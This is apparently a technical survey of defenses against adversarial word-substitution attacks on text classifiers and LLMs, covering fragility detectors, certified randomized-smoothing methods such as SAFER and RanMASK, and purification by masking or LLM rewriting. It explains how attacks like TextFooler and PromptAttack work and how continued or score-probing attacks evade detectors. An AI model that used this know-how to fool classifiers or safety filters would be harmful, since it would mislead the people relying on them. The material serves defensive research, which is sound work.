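The two explanations are hard to separate, as a small example shows. Suppose the margin, which is the score of the true label minus the score of the wrong one, starts at 4.0. An attacker finds three substitutes that lower it by 1.8, 1.3 and 1.1, regardless of the other words. The margin is now −0.2, so the attack stops. Undoing even the weakest substitute raises the margin to 0.9 and restores the label, although the substitutes don't interact.

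If the attacker adds two more substitutes, worth 1.0 and 0.9, the margin falls to −2.1, and undoing the strongest of the five still leaves it at −0.3. Three interacting substitutes might instead lower the margin by 6.0 together but by only 1.0 when any one is missing. The margin would then be −2.0, about as far past the boundary, but undoing any one of them would raise it to 3.0.

The masking test is already evidence against an interaction this strong. Masking 40% of the words has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of hitting at least one of three substitutes, and a 98% chance with eight, roughly the number TextFooler needed against BERT on news items of this length. If losing one substitute were enough to break an attack, far more than half of the attacked texts should have recovered. Masking also removes useful words, but the results on ordinary texts suggest that this lowers accuracy by less than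 ten points.

Dong and colleagues' own experiment supports the closeness explanation more directly. They made 100 copies of each attacked text and replaced at most four random words in each copy. On IMDb, 82.5% of the copies of TextFooler's texts regained the right label with a CNN, and 59.2% did with an LSTM. If TextFooler changed 6% of the words, as it did against BERT, four random replacements would miss all of its substitutes 78% of the time. Most of the recoveries must then have come from replacing words that the attack had not changed. It is unclear whether Dong and colleagues first discarded copies on which their two classifiers disagreed. Doing so would have raised these percentages.

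Random changes don't always restore the right label in most copies. For TextFooler's attacks on news items, only 38.0% of copies regained the right label with the CNN and 40.2% with the LSTM. These results contradict Dong and colleagues' statement that the share was above half in all cases. Because there are four topics, the right label could still win a vote with less than half of the copies, though the margin would be thin. Across datasets and classifiers, the share averaged 57% for TextFooler and 88% for TextBugger, which Dong and colleagues limited to synonym swaps.

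Ordinary texts are also close to the boundary in the sense that an attacker can often get a wrong label by changing a few words, so closeness needs a more careful definition. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes the same situation for images. A small change can give a natural image a wrong label, but only in a few directions, so random noise rarely has this effect. If an attacked image has barely crossed the boundary, noise can easily move it back. RS&V likewise measures how many of a text's neighbors have a different label, and this number can be high or low regardless of how close the nearest such neighbor is.

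Research on images also suggests that attacked inputs may be fragile for reasons other than low confidence. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) measured the curvature of the classifier's response around each image, that is, how quickly its slope changes, and found it about ten times greater around attacked images than around ordinary ones. Yet an attacker can remove this fragility. When Yu and colleagues optimized attacked images to withstand noise as well, the images became about as stable as real ones after roughly 100 steps.

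### Attacks that continue past the boundary

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, made the attacker continue with text too, searching until the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong label, or 70% on SNLI, a sentence-pair task like MNLI. On a five-point scale, people's ratings of how well the attacked texts preserved the original meaning fell only slightly, from 3.96 to 3.90 on SST-2 and from 4.11 to 4.08 on Yelp.

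Their detector, ADDMU, tests fragility in a way similar to RS&V. It makes up to 100 copies X_i with random words masked and averages the confidence that the original prediction y loses:

(1/N) Σ (1 − f(X_i)_y)

It combines this with a second score, which measures how much the classifier's output varies when random parts of the network are switched off. The table shows the share of TextFooler attacks on BERT that three detectors caught at a false positive rate of 10%. It lists results first for attacks that stopped at the first wrong label, then for those that continued. The simplest detector flags any text on which the classifier has low confidence.

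| Dataset | Low confidence | FGWS | ADDMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 64.0% → 31.2% | 62.9% → 61.8% | 67.1% → 62.0% |
| AG's News | 95.2% → 82.0% | 83.0% → 84.8% | 99.2% → 97.5% |
| Yelp | 73.9% → 66.0% | 67.1% → 72.2% | 78.7% → 72.8% |
| SNLI | 56.7% → 26.8% | 48.5% → 52.1% | 68.9% → 53.6% |

Checking the classifier's confidence takes only one query and detects ordinary attacks better than FGWS on all four datasets. Wang and colleagues did not include this check in their comparison, so part of RS&V's lead over FGWS may come from finding borderline texts, which the confidence check could also find with far fewer queries.

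However, the continued attacks show that closeness to the boundary isn't the whole explanation. On SST-2, low confidence identified only 12.8% of continued BAE attacks, barely more than its 10% false positive rate, while ADDMU caught 51.4%. These texts were fragile even though their confidence barely distinguished them from ordinary texts. The evidence is less clear on AG's News. Yin and colleagues chose the 90% threshold to match the average confidence on ordinary texts, but a low-confidence check still caught 82% of the continued TextFooler attacks, so many of them must have remained closer to the boundary than most ordinary texts. ADDMU's second score may also account for some of its success.

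Results for VoteTRANS support the same conclusion, but less strongly. On AG's News, its F1 was 96.5 against ordinary PWWS attacks on a CNN, and 79.2 when the attacks continued until the CNN was 90% confident in the wrong label. Only 19 attacked texts reached that confidence. If VoteTRANS used its usual second classifier, which PWWS hadn't attacked, that classifier's votes may also have helped it detect the attacks.

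Ordinary texts can be just as fragile. Nguyen-Son and colleagues give the example of an unattacked review sentence, "your children will be occupied for 72 minute", which the classifier labeled negative. Of 39 one-word replacements, 29 changed the label to positive. After PWWS attacked the sentence, only one of 42 replacements changed the label. The attack had made the label more stable, but a fragility test relies on attacked texts having less stable labels. Such sentences caused 40.7% of VoteTRANS's errors on short film reviews.

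There seems to be no published test of RS&V on continued attacks. A good test would pair each attacked text with an ordinary text of equal confidence and measure how often random synonyms change each one's label. If closeness to the decision boundary explains the fragility, the two labels should change about equally often. If the attacked texts change more often, a second test could replace only the attacker's substitutes in some copies and the same number of other words in the rest. If the substitutes interact, replacing them would change the label much more often than replacing other words, and undoing one substitute should restore more of the margin than it removed when the attacker tried it alone.

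## SAFER and RanMASK: random voting with a provable guarantee

Randomized Substitution and Vote withstood the attacks in its tests, but there is no proof that a stronger attack couldn't change the vote's result. SAFER and RanMASK also vote over randomly altered copies, but their way of making the copies limits how far an attacker can shift the vote. If the right label leads by more than that limit, no permitted attack can change the result. This technique, called randomized smoothing, was first developed for images.

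### How far an attacker can shift SAFER's vote

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses two sets for every word x. The synonym set S_x contains x and the replacements an attacker may use. The perturbation set P_x contains the words the defense draws its own replacements from. To make a random copy of a text X, SAFER replaces every word x with a word drawn uniformly at random from P_x. The classifier labels the copies, and SAFER returns the most frequent label. The vote share g(X)_y is the probability that a random copy gets the label y.

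The guarantee follows in five steps.

1. If an attacker replaces x with x', SAFER draws from P_x' instead of P_x. As long as the two sets are the same size, a word that belongs to both is as likely to come up after the attack as before.
2. The overlap of x is the share of P_x that remains after the worst substitution: q_x = min |P_x ∩ P_x'| / |P_x| over all x' in S_x. An overlap of 1 means that no permitted substitution changes the set at all.
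3. Suppose the attacker may change R words. SAFER draws each replacement independently, so the overlaps multiply. The worst case is a change to the R words with the smallest overlaps, which gives q_X = 1 − q_1 · q_2 · … · q_R. At least a share 1 − q_X of the copies could then have come from either text, with the same probability.
4. These shared copies vote the same way before and after the attack. At worst, all the other copies voted for the true label y before the attack, and all vote for the runner-up z after it. So y loses at most q_X, and z gains at most q_X.
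5. The label y therefore stays ahead if g(X)_y − g(X)_z > 2q_X.

None of these steps depends on how the classifier works, so the guarantee holds for BERT as well as for smaller networks. Ye and colleagues also prove that this bound is the tightest possible from the vote shares alone, because some classifier with the same shares would lose the full amount the bound allows.

### The restaurant review, with numbers

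In an example with invented numbers, the classifier labels 80% of the copies of "Our server was great and we had perfect service" positive and 20% negative, a lead of 0.60. The overlaps are 0.85 for "had", 0.88 for "service", 0.90 for "great", 0.95 for "perfect" and 1 for the other words.

| Words the attacker may change (R) | Product of the smallest overlaps | q_X | Lowest possible positive share | Certified? |
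|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.150 | 65.0% | yes |
| 2 | 0.748 | 0.252 | 54.8% | yes |
| 3 | 0.673 | 0.327 | 47.3% | no |
| 4 | 0.640 | 0.360 | 44.0% | no |

No two substitutions from the table can make this review negative. With three, the proof fails, but that doesn't mean an attack exists.

### Why the vote needs thousands of copies

If each of the four words has 100 possible replacements, the review already has 100 million copies, too many to classify. SAFER therefore estimates the vote shares from n random copies and allows for the sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random draws can stray from its true value, the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the observed lead exceeds

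2q_X + 2 √((ln(1/δ) + ln m) / 2n)

where m is the number of labels. Ye and colleagues used n = 5,000 and δ = 0.01. For two labels, the extra term is then 0.046. The review passes for R = 2, since its lead of 0.60 exceeds 0.504 + 0.046. With 1,000 copies the term would be 0.103, and the review would fail. With the 25 copies that Randomized Substitution and Vote makes, it would be 0.65, so even a text with perfect overlap would need a lead of 65 points.

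The guarantee covers the vote over all possible copies. A service that votes over only a small sample of them can still return the wrong label when the labels' vote shares are close.

### Keeping the overlap high

The hardest case is R = L, where the attacker may change every word. The lead cannot exceed 1, so q_X must be below one half. For a 215-word film review, this requires an average overlap above 99.7%, so nearly every word needs an overlap of exactly 1.

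SAFER achieves this by grouping words that are linked by a chain of synonyms of any length. If a group has fewer than K words, the whole group becomes the perturbation set of each member. Swapping one member for another then has no effect on the copies, much as a swap within one of SEM's clusters does not change the encoded text. In a larger group, each word's perturbation set contains its K nearest members, so the overlap can fall below 1.

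A larger K improves the overlap but adds less similar words. These are the results for a CNN on IMDb with R = L. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the vote labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

| K | Accuracy on ordinary texts | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

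At K = 100, certified accuracy was slightly above the 79.7% of the best classifier trained with interval bounds. With BERT, SAFER reached 87.4%. An undefended BERT scored 91% on ordinary reviews and 20.1% under TextFooler. Ye and colleagues trained the classifiers on randomly altered texts, adjusting only the top layers of BERT.

Certified accuracy was much lower on Amazon reviews, which have five labels. It was 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for interval bounds. A classifier that gave every text the same label would be certified on every text it got right, or 20% of all texts if the labels were equally common.

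All of these guarantees cover only substitutes from the synonym table, which treats two words as synonyms if their counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

### RanMASK hides words instead of replacing them

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced RanMASK, which doesn't need a synonym table. It keeps k randomly chosen words of a text and replaces each of the others with a mask token. If this masks every word the attacker changed, the result is identical to masking the same positions in the original text, whatever the substitutes were.

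For a text of h words, d of them changed, the chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. Only these copies can change their vote. Let p be the vote share of the true label for the original text, and β its share among the copies that show a changed position. The attack can then cost the label at most βΔ, so the label is safe if p − βΔ > 0.5.

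The table applies this to a news item of 43 words, of which each copy shows four.

| Changed words | All hidden in | Vote share needed if β = 1 | Vote share needed if β = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% of copies | 59.3% | 55.1% |
| 2 | 82.1% | 67.9% | 60.9% |
| 3 | 74.1% | 75.9% | 67.5% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 83.4% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 59.8% | 90.2% | 83.6% |
| 6 | 53.5% | 96.5% | 93.4% |
| 7 | 47.7% | impossible | impossible |

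RanMASK also estimates p by sampling. In the journal version of the paper, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 5,000 to compute a lower limit for p that holds with 95% confidence. They used the Clopper-Pearson method, which works directly with the binomial distribution. If 4,500 of the 5,000 copies get the chosen label, the lower limit is about 89%.

### Two problems with RanMASK's published guarantees

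The value of β depends on which words the attacker changes, which the defender can't know. Setting β = 1 is always safe. Zeng and colleagues set β = p instead, because β was close to p when averaged over random choices of changed words, although attackers don't choose words at random.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each copy of a 20-word text shows one word, and 12 of the words produce a positive vote and 8 a negative one, so p = 0.60. For three changed words Δ = 0.15, and the rule with β = p gives 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.51, which is enough for a certificate. But an attacker can replace three of the positive words with words the classifier treats as negative, which reduces the positive share to 9 in 20 and changes the label. With β = 1, the certificate would cover only one changed word. The published certificates are therefore estimates rather than strict proofs.

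The published word counts also appear to be one too high. The table shows the median number of certified words, meaning the largest d for which at least half of the texts have a certificate. The classifier was RoBERTa, tested on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

| Share of words hidden | AG's News: accuracy | AG's News: median words | SST-2: accuracy | SST-2: median words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
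| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

When RanMASK hides 40% of the words, a single changed word stays visible in about 60% of the copies. Even if all copies of the original text agreed, the proof could guarantee only the other 40% of the votes, so a median of one word is impossible. The printed algorithm increases d until the test fails, then returns that d instead of the previous one. If the experiments used the same code, the headline results of five words on AG's News and two on SST-2 should be four and one. *MaskPure* (2024), which follows a similar procedure, also lists a median of one word with only 10% of the words hidden.

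An independent test gave a similar result. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) ran RanMASK on AG's News with 80% of the words hidden and found a median certificate of two words, compared with the three reported by Zeng and colleagues. They also tested longer texts, using 4,000 copies for each certificate. The table gives their best setting for each dataset.

| Dataset | Average length | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, RanMASK | Median certified words |
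|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 38 words | 94.8% | 93.9% | 2 |
| IMDb | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9% | 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 90.1% | 7 |

Longer texts don't allow many more changes, because the limit depends mainly on the share of words hidden. At 90%, the chance of hiding all seven changed words is 0.9^7, or 48%, so the maximum is six for a text of any length, which the spam and unreliable-news results have already reached. Hiding 95% raises the maximum to 13 but leaves the classifier only one word in 20.

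Hiding words lowers accuracy more in sentiment classification than in topic classification. If "love" is the only positive word in a sentence, hiding more than half of the words removes it from most copies.

### What each certificate covers

| | SAFER | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements | words in the defender's synonym table | any word or misspelling | any word or misspelling |
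| Number of changes | up to every word | a few words | a few words |
| Insertions and deletions | no | no | yes |

Huang and colleagues' own method, CERT-ED, deletes words at random instead of masking them, which lets its guarantee cover insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. A single inserted word, as in some versions of BAE, voids the certificates of both SAFER and RanMASK. If CERT-ED deletes each word with probability p, the guarantee for r edits requires a lead of at least 2(1 − p^r), which is SAFER's condition with 1 − p^r in place of q_X. CERT-ED's median certificates were at least as large as RanMASK's on all five datasets, and it was more accurate on ordinary texts on all but AG's News.

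RanMASK's certificates cover too few word substitutions to guarantee protection against typical attacks, though RanMASK might still withstand them. Against an undefended BERT, TextFooler changed roughly 13 words per film review and 9 per news item.

RanMASK's guarantee is also broader than a defender would want. It covers every replacement of d words, including replacing "great" with "dreadful", which should change the label of a short review. A good sentiment classifier therefore can't have large certificates on short sentences. SAFER avoids this problem to the extent that its table contains only real synonyms.

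### Accuracy under attack

Zeng and colleagues attacked both SAFER and RanMASK on AG's News, with BERT as the classifier and 100 copies per text. They tried combining the predictions for the copies by counting the labels and by averaging the raw scores.

| System | Combination | Ordinary texts | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | – | 93.0% | 5.6% | 16.3% |
| SAFER | labels | 95.4% | 78.6% | 63.4% |
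| SAFER | scores | 94.6% | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | labels | 90.3% | 51.9% | 46.3% |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | scores | 91.3% | 47.3% | 38.3% |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | labels | 93.9% | 68.6% | 63.0% |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | scores | 94.4% | 13.2% | 25.6% |

Counting labels seems to protect far better than averaging scores, in large part because of a weakness in the attacks. When nearly all copies get the same label, removing or replacing one word barely changes the vote shares, so TextFooler can't identify which words matter. For example, RanMASK with 5% of the words hidden keeps 68.6% accuracy even though it can certify almost nothing. Zeng and colleagues consider label counting useful in a real service but recommend averaging scores when comparing defenses. An attack that uses only labels, or that changes several words at once, would not depend on small changes in the vote shares.

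The proof for SAFER applies when it counts predicted labels, so SAFER's low accuracy with averaged scores doesn't contradict it. In this test SAFER also used the same synonym table as TextFooler, an advantage that accounted for more than half of SAFER's gain in the benchmark by Li and colleagues.

RanMASK did worse on sentiment. With RoBERTa on SST-2 and 30% of the words hidden, accuracy under TextFooler was 12.9%, compared with 5.4% for the undefended classifier. Hiding the words to which a language model assigned the lowest probability, instead of random ones, raised accuracy under attack to 23.4% but lowered accuracy on ordinary texts from 92.7% to 90.6%.

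### Relatives without a proof

Random Substitution Encoding, Wang and Wang's alternative to SEM, classifies a single copy of the text with random synonyms in it instead of taking a vote. On AG's News, its accuracy under PWWS was 84 to 90%, compared with 63 to 70% for undefended networks. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues replace each word's vector with a random blend of that vector and its synonyms' vectors, then combine the predictions for 16 such copies. With an LSTM on IMDb, their method had 77.2% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 8.1% for a similar ensemble using plain random synonyms. Most of the benefit came from training, since leaving synonyms of synonyms out of the training blends lowered accuracy by 45 points, while using one copy instead of 16 lowered it by only 9.

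### Certified defenses in 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to keep the altered copies readable and to reduce the number of classifier runs. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) shows why readability matters, using a classifier for prompts that combine text and images. Randomly replacing 10% of the text lowered the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 75.7%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 32.4%. When only words appended to the prompt could be replaced, accuracy at the 25% rate was 94.9%, but the certificate then covers only attacks on those words.

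*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to large language models. A language model first shortens the text to its most informative words. CluCERT then hides some of these, fills the gaps with synonyms, groups the copies by meaning and counts votes only in the largest group. The copies are easier to read than masked ones, but the certificate counts changes to the shortened text, while an attacker edits the full text and may affect which words the model keeps. The synonyms are also a problem because RanMASK's argument requires that a hidden word leave no trace in the copy, and a synonym reveals something about the word it replaces.

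*RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to search ranking, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) passes the altered text through a denoiser before classifying it.

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) doesn't use voting, but trains a CNN or LSTM so that small changes to its word vectors can have only a limited effect on its output. It reports "certified robust accuracy" of up to 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, but that figure is accuracy under a particular attack, measured only on texts the classifier had labeled correctly before the attack. The CNN labeled 63.3% of ordinary texts correctly, compared with 72.6% without the defense, so it would label about 57% of all texts correctly under that attack.

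Certification still takes thousands of classifier runs per text. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of these runs with a quick test calibrated on a sample of ordinary inputs. In an experiment on images, this reduced the total from 2,000 runs per input to 51, but the share of certified inputs fell from 70.1% to 56.1%. The guarantee is also weaker because it holds only on average. An attacker may still change the label of some approved inputs, but the expected share of such inputs among all inputs is kept to a chosen limit, 5% in this experiment. An operator could accept that for a spam filter handling many similar messages, but it doesn't prove that any particular message is safe.

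## Rewriting every input: masking and refilling, and purification by large language models

RanMASK classifies copies of the text with some words masked, so an operator has to train the classifier on masked text. A language model can instead fill the gaps first, so that the classifier receives complete sentences. This is a form of purification, in which the system changes every text because the defender doesn't know which ones an attacker has altered. Purification can't miss an attack by failing to flag it, as DISP can, but any evidence lost in the rewriting lowers accuracy even when nobody is attacking.

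### Masking and refilling

*Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) adapts purification from image classification, where a defender adds random noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attack. For text, the method uses masks instead of noise.

1. The system makes N = 10 copies of the input.
2. In each copy, it hides randomly chosen words behind masks and inserts extra masks at random positions.
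3. A masked language model fills in every mask, which gives the copies X_1, …, X_N.
4. The classifier computes its confidences for each copy, and the system returns the label with the highest average, (1/N) Σ f(X_i)_y.

Li and colleagues train a single BERT to fill in masked words and classify text, learning both tasks together. During training, they also shift the word vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, so that it learns to give the right answers despite these shifts. Because the full system depends on this training, an operator can't simply add it to an existing classifier.

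In the tests, the attacker sent every query to the purified system. The table shows accuracy with BERT by the number of replacements the attacker could consider for each word.

| Dataset | System | Ordinary texts | TextFooler, 12 / 50 candidates | BERT-Attack, 12 / 48 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | undefended | 94.1% | 20.4% / 2.8% | 18.5% / 3.2% |
| IMDb | purified | 93.0% | 81.5% / 51.0% | 76.7% / 44.5% |
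| AG's News | undefended | 92.0% | 32.8% / 19.4% | 34.3% / 14.1% |
| AG's News | purified | 90.6% | 61.5% / 34.9% | 49.7% / 22.5% |

Purification works well on long reviews when the attacker has a short list of candidate substitutes for each word, but much less well on news items when the list is long. Li and colleagues argue that long lists damage the meaning of the text, which is probably true, but TextFooler normally uses 50 candidates.

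Most of the benefit comes from averaging over several refilled copies. On 100 IMDb reviews, TextFooler with 12 candidates reduced an undefended BERT to 10% accuracy. With a separate filler and classifier and no special training, accuracy was 20% for a single refilled copy and 72% for ten. Joint training raised the ten-copy result to 76%, and adversarial training raised it to 86%. A single refilled copy also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 94% to 87%, but ten copies restored it to 94%, evidently because refilling destroys different evidence in each copy.

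The refilled copies keep many of the attacker's words. In one review, TextFooler changed "avid consumer" to "amateur consumers", and all four published copies still contain "amateur consumers". Two also turn the reviewer's "powerboards" into skateboards. The classifier still correctly rated every copy as positive, with scores of 76 to 81%.

### MaskPure and its three ways of combining the copies

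*MaskPure* uses the same basic procedure but has separate models for refilling and classifying. It makes 11 copies of each input and masks 30% of the words in each copy. A BERT trained to fill masks in the dataset's own training texts fills in the missing words. The classifier is another, ordinary BERT that needs no further training.

The attacked review "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services" has nine words, so each copy would keep six and hide three. The refills (in italics) and confidences in the three copies below are invented.

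| Hidden words | Refilled copy | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| tremendous, assumed, services | Our server was *friendly* and we *had* faultless *food* | 0.97 |
| Our, tremendous, we | *The* server was *down* and *they* assumed faultless services | 0.12 |
| server, and, faultless | Our *stay* was tremendous *as* we assumed *free* services | 0.83 |

In the second copy, the refilled text treats the server as a computer. Each copy has only three masks, so none can hide all four of the attacker's substitutions. Even if a long text had only two changed words, a copy would hide both 9% of the time (0.3²). MaskPure must therefore work mostly by breaking up the attacker's combination of words, since it rarely removes them all.

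The system can combine the copies in three ways. Averaging the confidences gives 0.64 for positive. Counting labels gives two votes out of three, or 0.67. A third rule, "naive max", reports 1 for the winning label and 0 for the other. All three return "positive", but they reveal different amounts to an attacker. If another substitution lowers the third copy's confidence from 0.83 to 0.70, the attacker can see the average drop to 0.60, while the other two outputs don't change.

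The next table gives accuracy under TextFooler. The attack again ran against the purified system, with BERT as the classifier.

| Dataset | Candidates | Undefended | Mask-and-refill, averaging | MaskPure, averaging | MaskPure, counting labels | MaskPure, naive max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 12 | 29.5% | 61.5% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 85.8% |
| AG's News | 50 | 16.5% | 34.9% | 53.5% | 69.3% | 84.0% |
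| IMDb | 12 | 5.3% | 81.5% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 82.0% |
| IMDb | 50 | 0.9% | 51.0% | – | – | 64.0% |

MaskPure's accuracy on ordinary news items was about 96%, the same as without the defense. Its IMDb results come from only 100 reviews, so differences of a few points mean little.

With 12 candidates on AG's News, MaskPure's best result is 24 points above mask-and-refill's. The lead shrinks to 2.4 points when both average their confidences, so nearly all of it comes from hiding the scores. With 50 candidates, MaskPure still leads by 19 points under averaging, perhaps because its filler is trained separately. Counting labels gave SAFER and RanMASK a similar boost. Here too, the 84.0% probably overstates the protection, because some attacks need only the predicted label.

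### Models trained to rewrite whole sentences

A mask filler leaves most of the text as it was. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a model that turns one text into another, to undo an attack completely. They attacked the training texts with TextFooler and saved every intermediate version as well as the final one. The rewriter, ATINTER, learned to turn each saved version back into the original and to leave ordinary texts unchanged.

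They then let attackers send unlimited queries to the rewriter and classifier together. Under TextFooler, the share of correctly classified texts that kept their label rose from 18.2% to 73.0% on AG's News, but only from 4.8% to 24.0% on SST-2. Under BAE, the share on SST-2 barely rose (33.9% to 34.2%). Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by half a point at most. Classifying a text took 95 milliseconds, compared with 22 for a defense that only retrains the classifier.

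Larger rewriters did better. Across five attacks on SST-2, the undefended classifier kept an average of 20.4% of its correct labels. A rewriter with 60 million parameters raised this to 21.9%, and one with 3 billion raised it to 45.9%.

*GenFighter* (Islam, Serra and Jajodia, 2024) uses T5 differently. It paraphrases the input several times and measures how closely each version resembles the training data, using a statistical model of the classifier's internal features. It keeps the versions that fit best, paraphrases them again if they still look unusual, and classifies the input by a vote weighted by fit. Under TextFooler, this raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 49.6% to 79.7% on AG's News and from 33.6% to 60.9% on SST-2. Under BERT-Attack on SST-2, accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 27.6%. With the T5 paraphraser alone, accuracy on AG's News under TextFooler was 45.4%, below the 49.6% without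 any defense.

### Asking a large language model to clean the text

A large language model can rewrite text on request, without training on attacked examples. Much then depends on what the prompt tells it.

In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 news items that TextFooler had altered and asked for a new sentence with the same meaning. A BERT classifier labeled 81.3% of the results correctly. However, the prompt contained the correct label, which a real service wouldn't know, and asked for a sentence that the classifier would assign to it. Without the instruction to match the correct label, accuracy was 78%. When the prompt contained only the altered text and a request for a paraphrase, accuracy was 52.7%, which is the safest estimate of the method's accuracy in practice.

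Moraffah and colleagues list their 81.3% for GPT-3.5 beside the 34.9% for mask-and-refill, but the tests are not equivalent because GPT-3.5 was tested against a static attack and mask-and-refill against an adaptive one.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) got the strongest result for a language-model purifier that doesn't need the correct label, in *Reformulation is All You Need*. GPT-4o paraphrases the text, summarizes it, and translates it into another language and back. The classifier labels all three versions, and the majority label becomes the final answer. Under TextFooler, accuracy rose from 4.7% to 79.1%, and under PWWS from 12.3% to 82.0%. On ordinary texts it was 92.1%, compared with 91.7% without rewriting. Three small GPT-2 models, trained to imitate GPT-4o's rewrites of 10,000 sentences, reached 74.0% under TextFooler and 88.8% on ordinary texts. An operator can run these models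 locally instead of sending users' texts to an outside company.

These attacks were static too. The results table is labelled AG's News and RoBERTa in its caption but SST-2 and BERT in the text. The figures appear to be for SST-2, because ATINTER's 24.2% in the table is close to its published 24.0% on SST-2 and far from its 73.0% on AG's News. Every percentage corresponds to a whole number of texts out of 277. If 277 texts were tested, the improvement on ordinary texts is one text, and the 79.1% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

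### LLAMOS and ExplainableGuard

Two other purifiers protect a large language model acting as the classifier. In *Large Language Model Sentinel*, Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024) wrote a prompt for a purifier called LLAMOS. The prompt describes the classification task, states that the text may be the product of an attack, and instructs the purifier to leave natural texts alone and change attacked ones so that they get the correct label. It also instructs the purifier to change as few characters as possible, correct spelling, remove stray symbols and keep the sentence coherent.

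*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning, to check each text for odd characters, then odd words, then problems of structure and meaning. The model then decides whether the text is an attack and returns a cleaned version with a short explanation of its changes.

Both groups used PromptAttack, which instructs a language model to alter a text so that its label changes. Its nine methods include synonym substitution, typos, added words and paraphrasing. The table gives the attack's success rate against GPT-3.5, so lower is better. The RTE task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The stronger version of the attack shows the attacking model examples of successful changes.

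| Dataset | Version of the attack | Undefended | LLAMOS | ExplainableGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | standard | 56.0% | 23.8% | 40.9% |
| SST-2 | stronger | 75.2% | 48.9% | 48.6% |
| RTE | standard | 34.3% | 8.9% | 13.2% |
| RTE | stronger | 36.1% | 9.6% | 10.3% |

LLAMOS is clearly better against the standard attack on SST-2, and the two perform similarly in the other tests. When the attack replaced at most two words with synonyms, GPT-3.5 with LLAMOS labeled 85.0% of SST-2 sentences correctly. Without LLAMOS, it labeled 97.7% of unaltered sentences correctly. On IMDb, ExplainableGuard lowered the attack's success rate modestly, from 38.7% to 30.1%, and Guan and colleagues consider the system too slow for real-time use.

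Their explanations did impress readers. Two annotators rated 40 successful defenses, and in 72.5% of cases at least one said they would trust the system on similar inputs, compared with 42.5% for explanations produced without step-by-step reasoning. The sample contained no failed defenses, so it doesn't show whether the explanations help people notice a bad rewrite.

Lin and colleagues also had an attacker and LLAMOS take turns altering the same texts. Accuracy was 96.1% after the first cleaning, 56.3% after the next attack and 84.4% after the next cleaning. By the fifth round, cleaning raised accuracy to 90.6% and the attack that followed lowered it to 28.1%. This was not an adaptive test, because the attacker's texts did not pass through LLAMOS before reaching the classifier. The results show that a cleaned text is still easy to attack, but not whether an attacker could write a text that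 stays misleading after cleaning.

### DiffuseDef: cleaning the internal representation

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, leave the words alone and purify the numbers that BERT computes from them. BERT turns the text into a set of vectors h, and DiffuseDef makes ten copies of h with a little random noise ε:

h' = √a · h + √(1 − a) · ε

With a = 0.9999, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01. A small network, trained on ordinary texts to estimate the added noise, then subtracts its estimate in five steps. These five steps remove more than the one step of noise just added, so they can also shift h back toward the vectors of ordinary texts. The classifier labels the average of the ten results. Since BERT runs only once, the process takes about six times the computation of BERT alone, compared with ten times for SAFER or RanMASK with ten copies.

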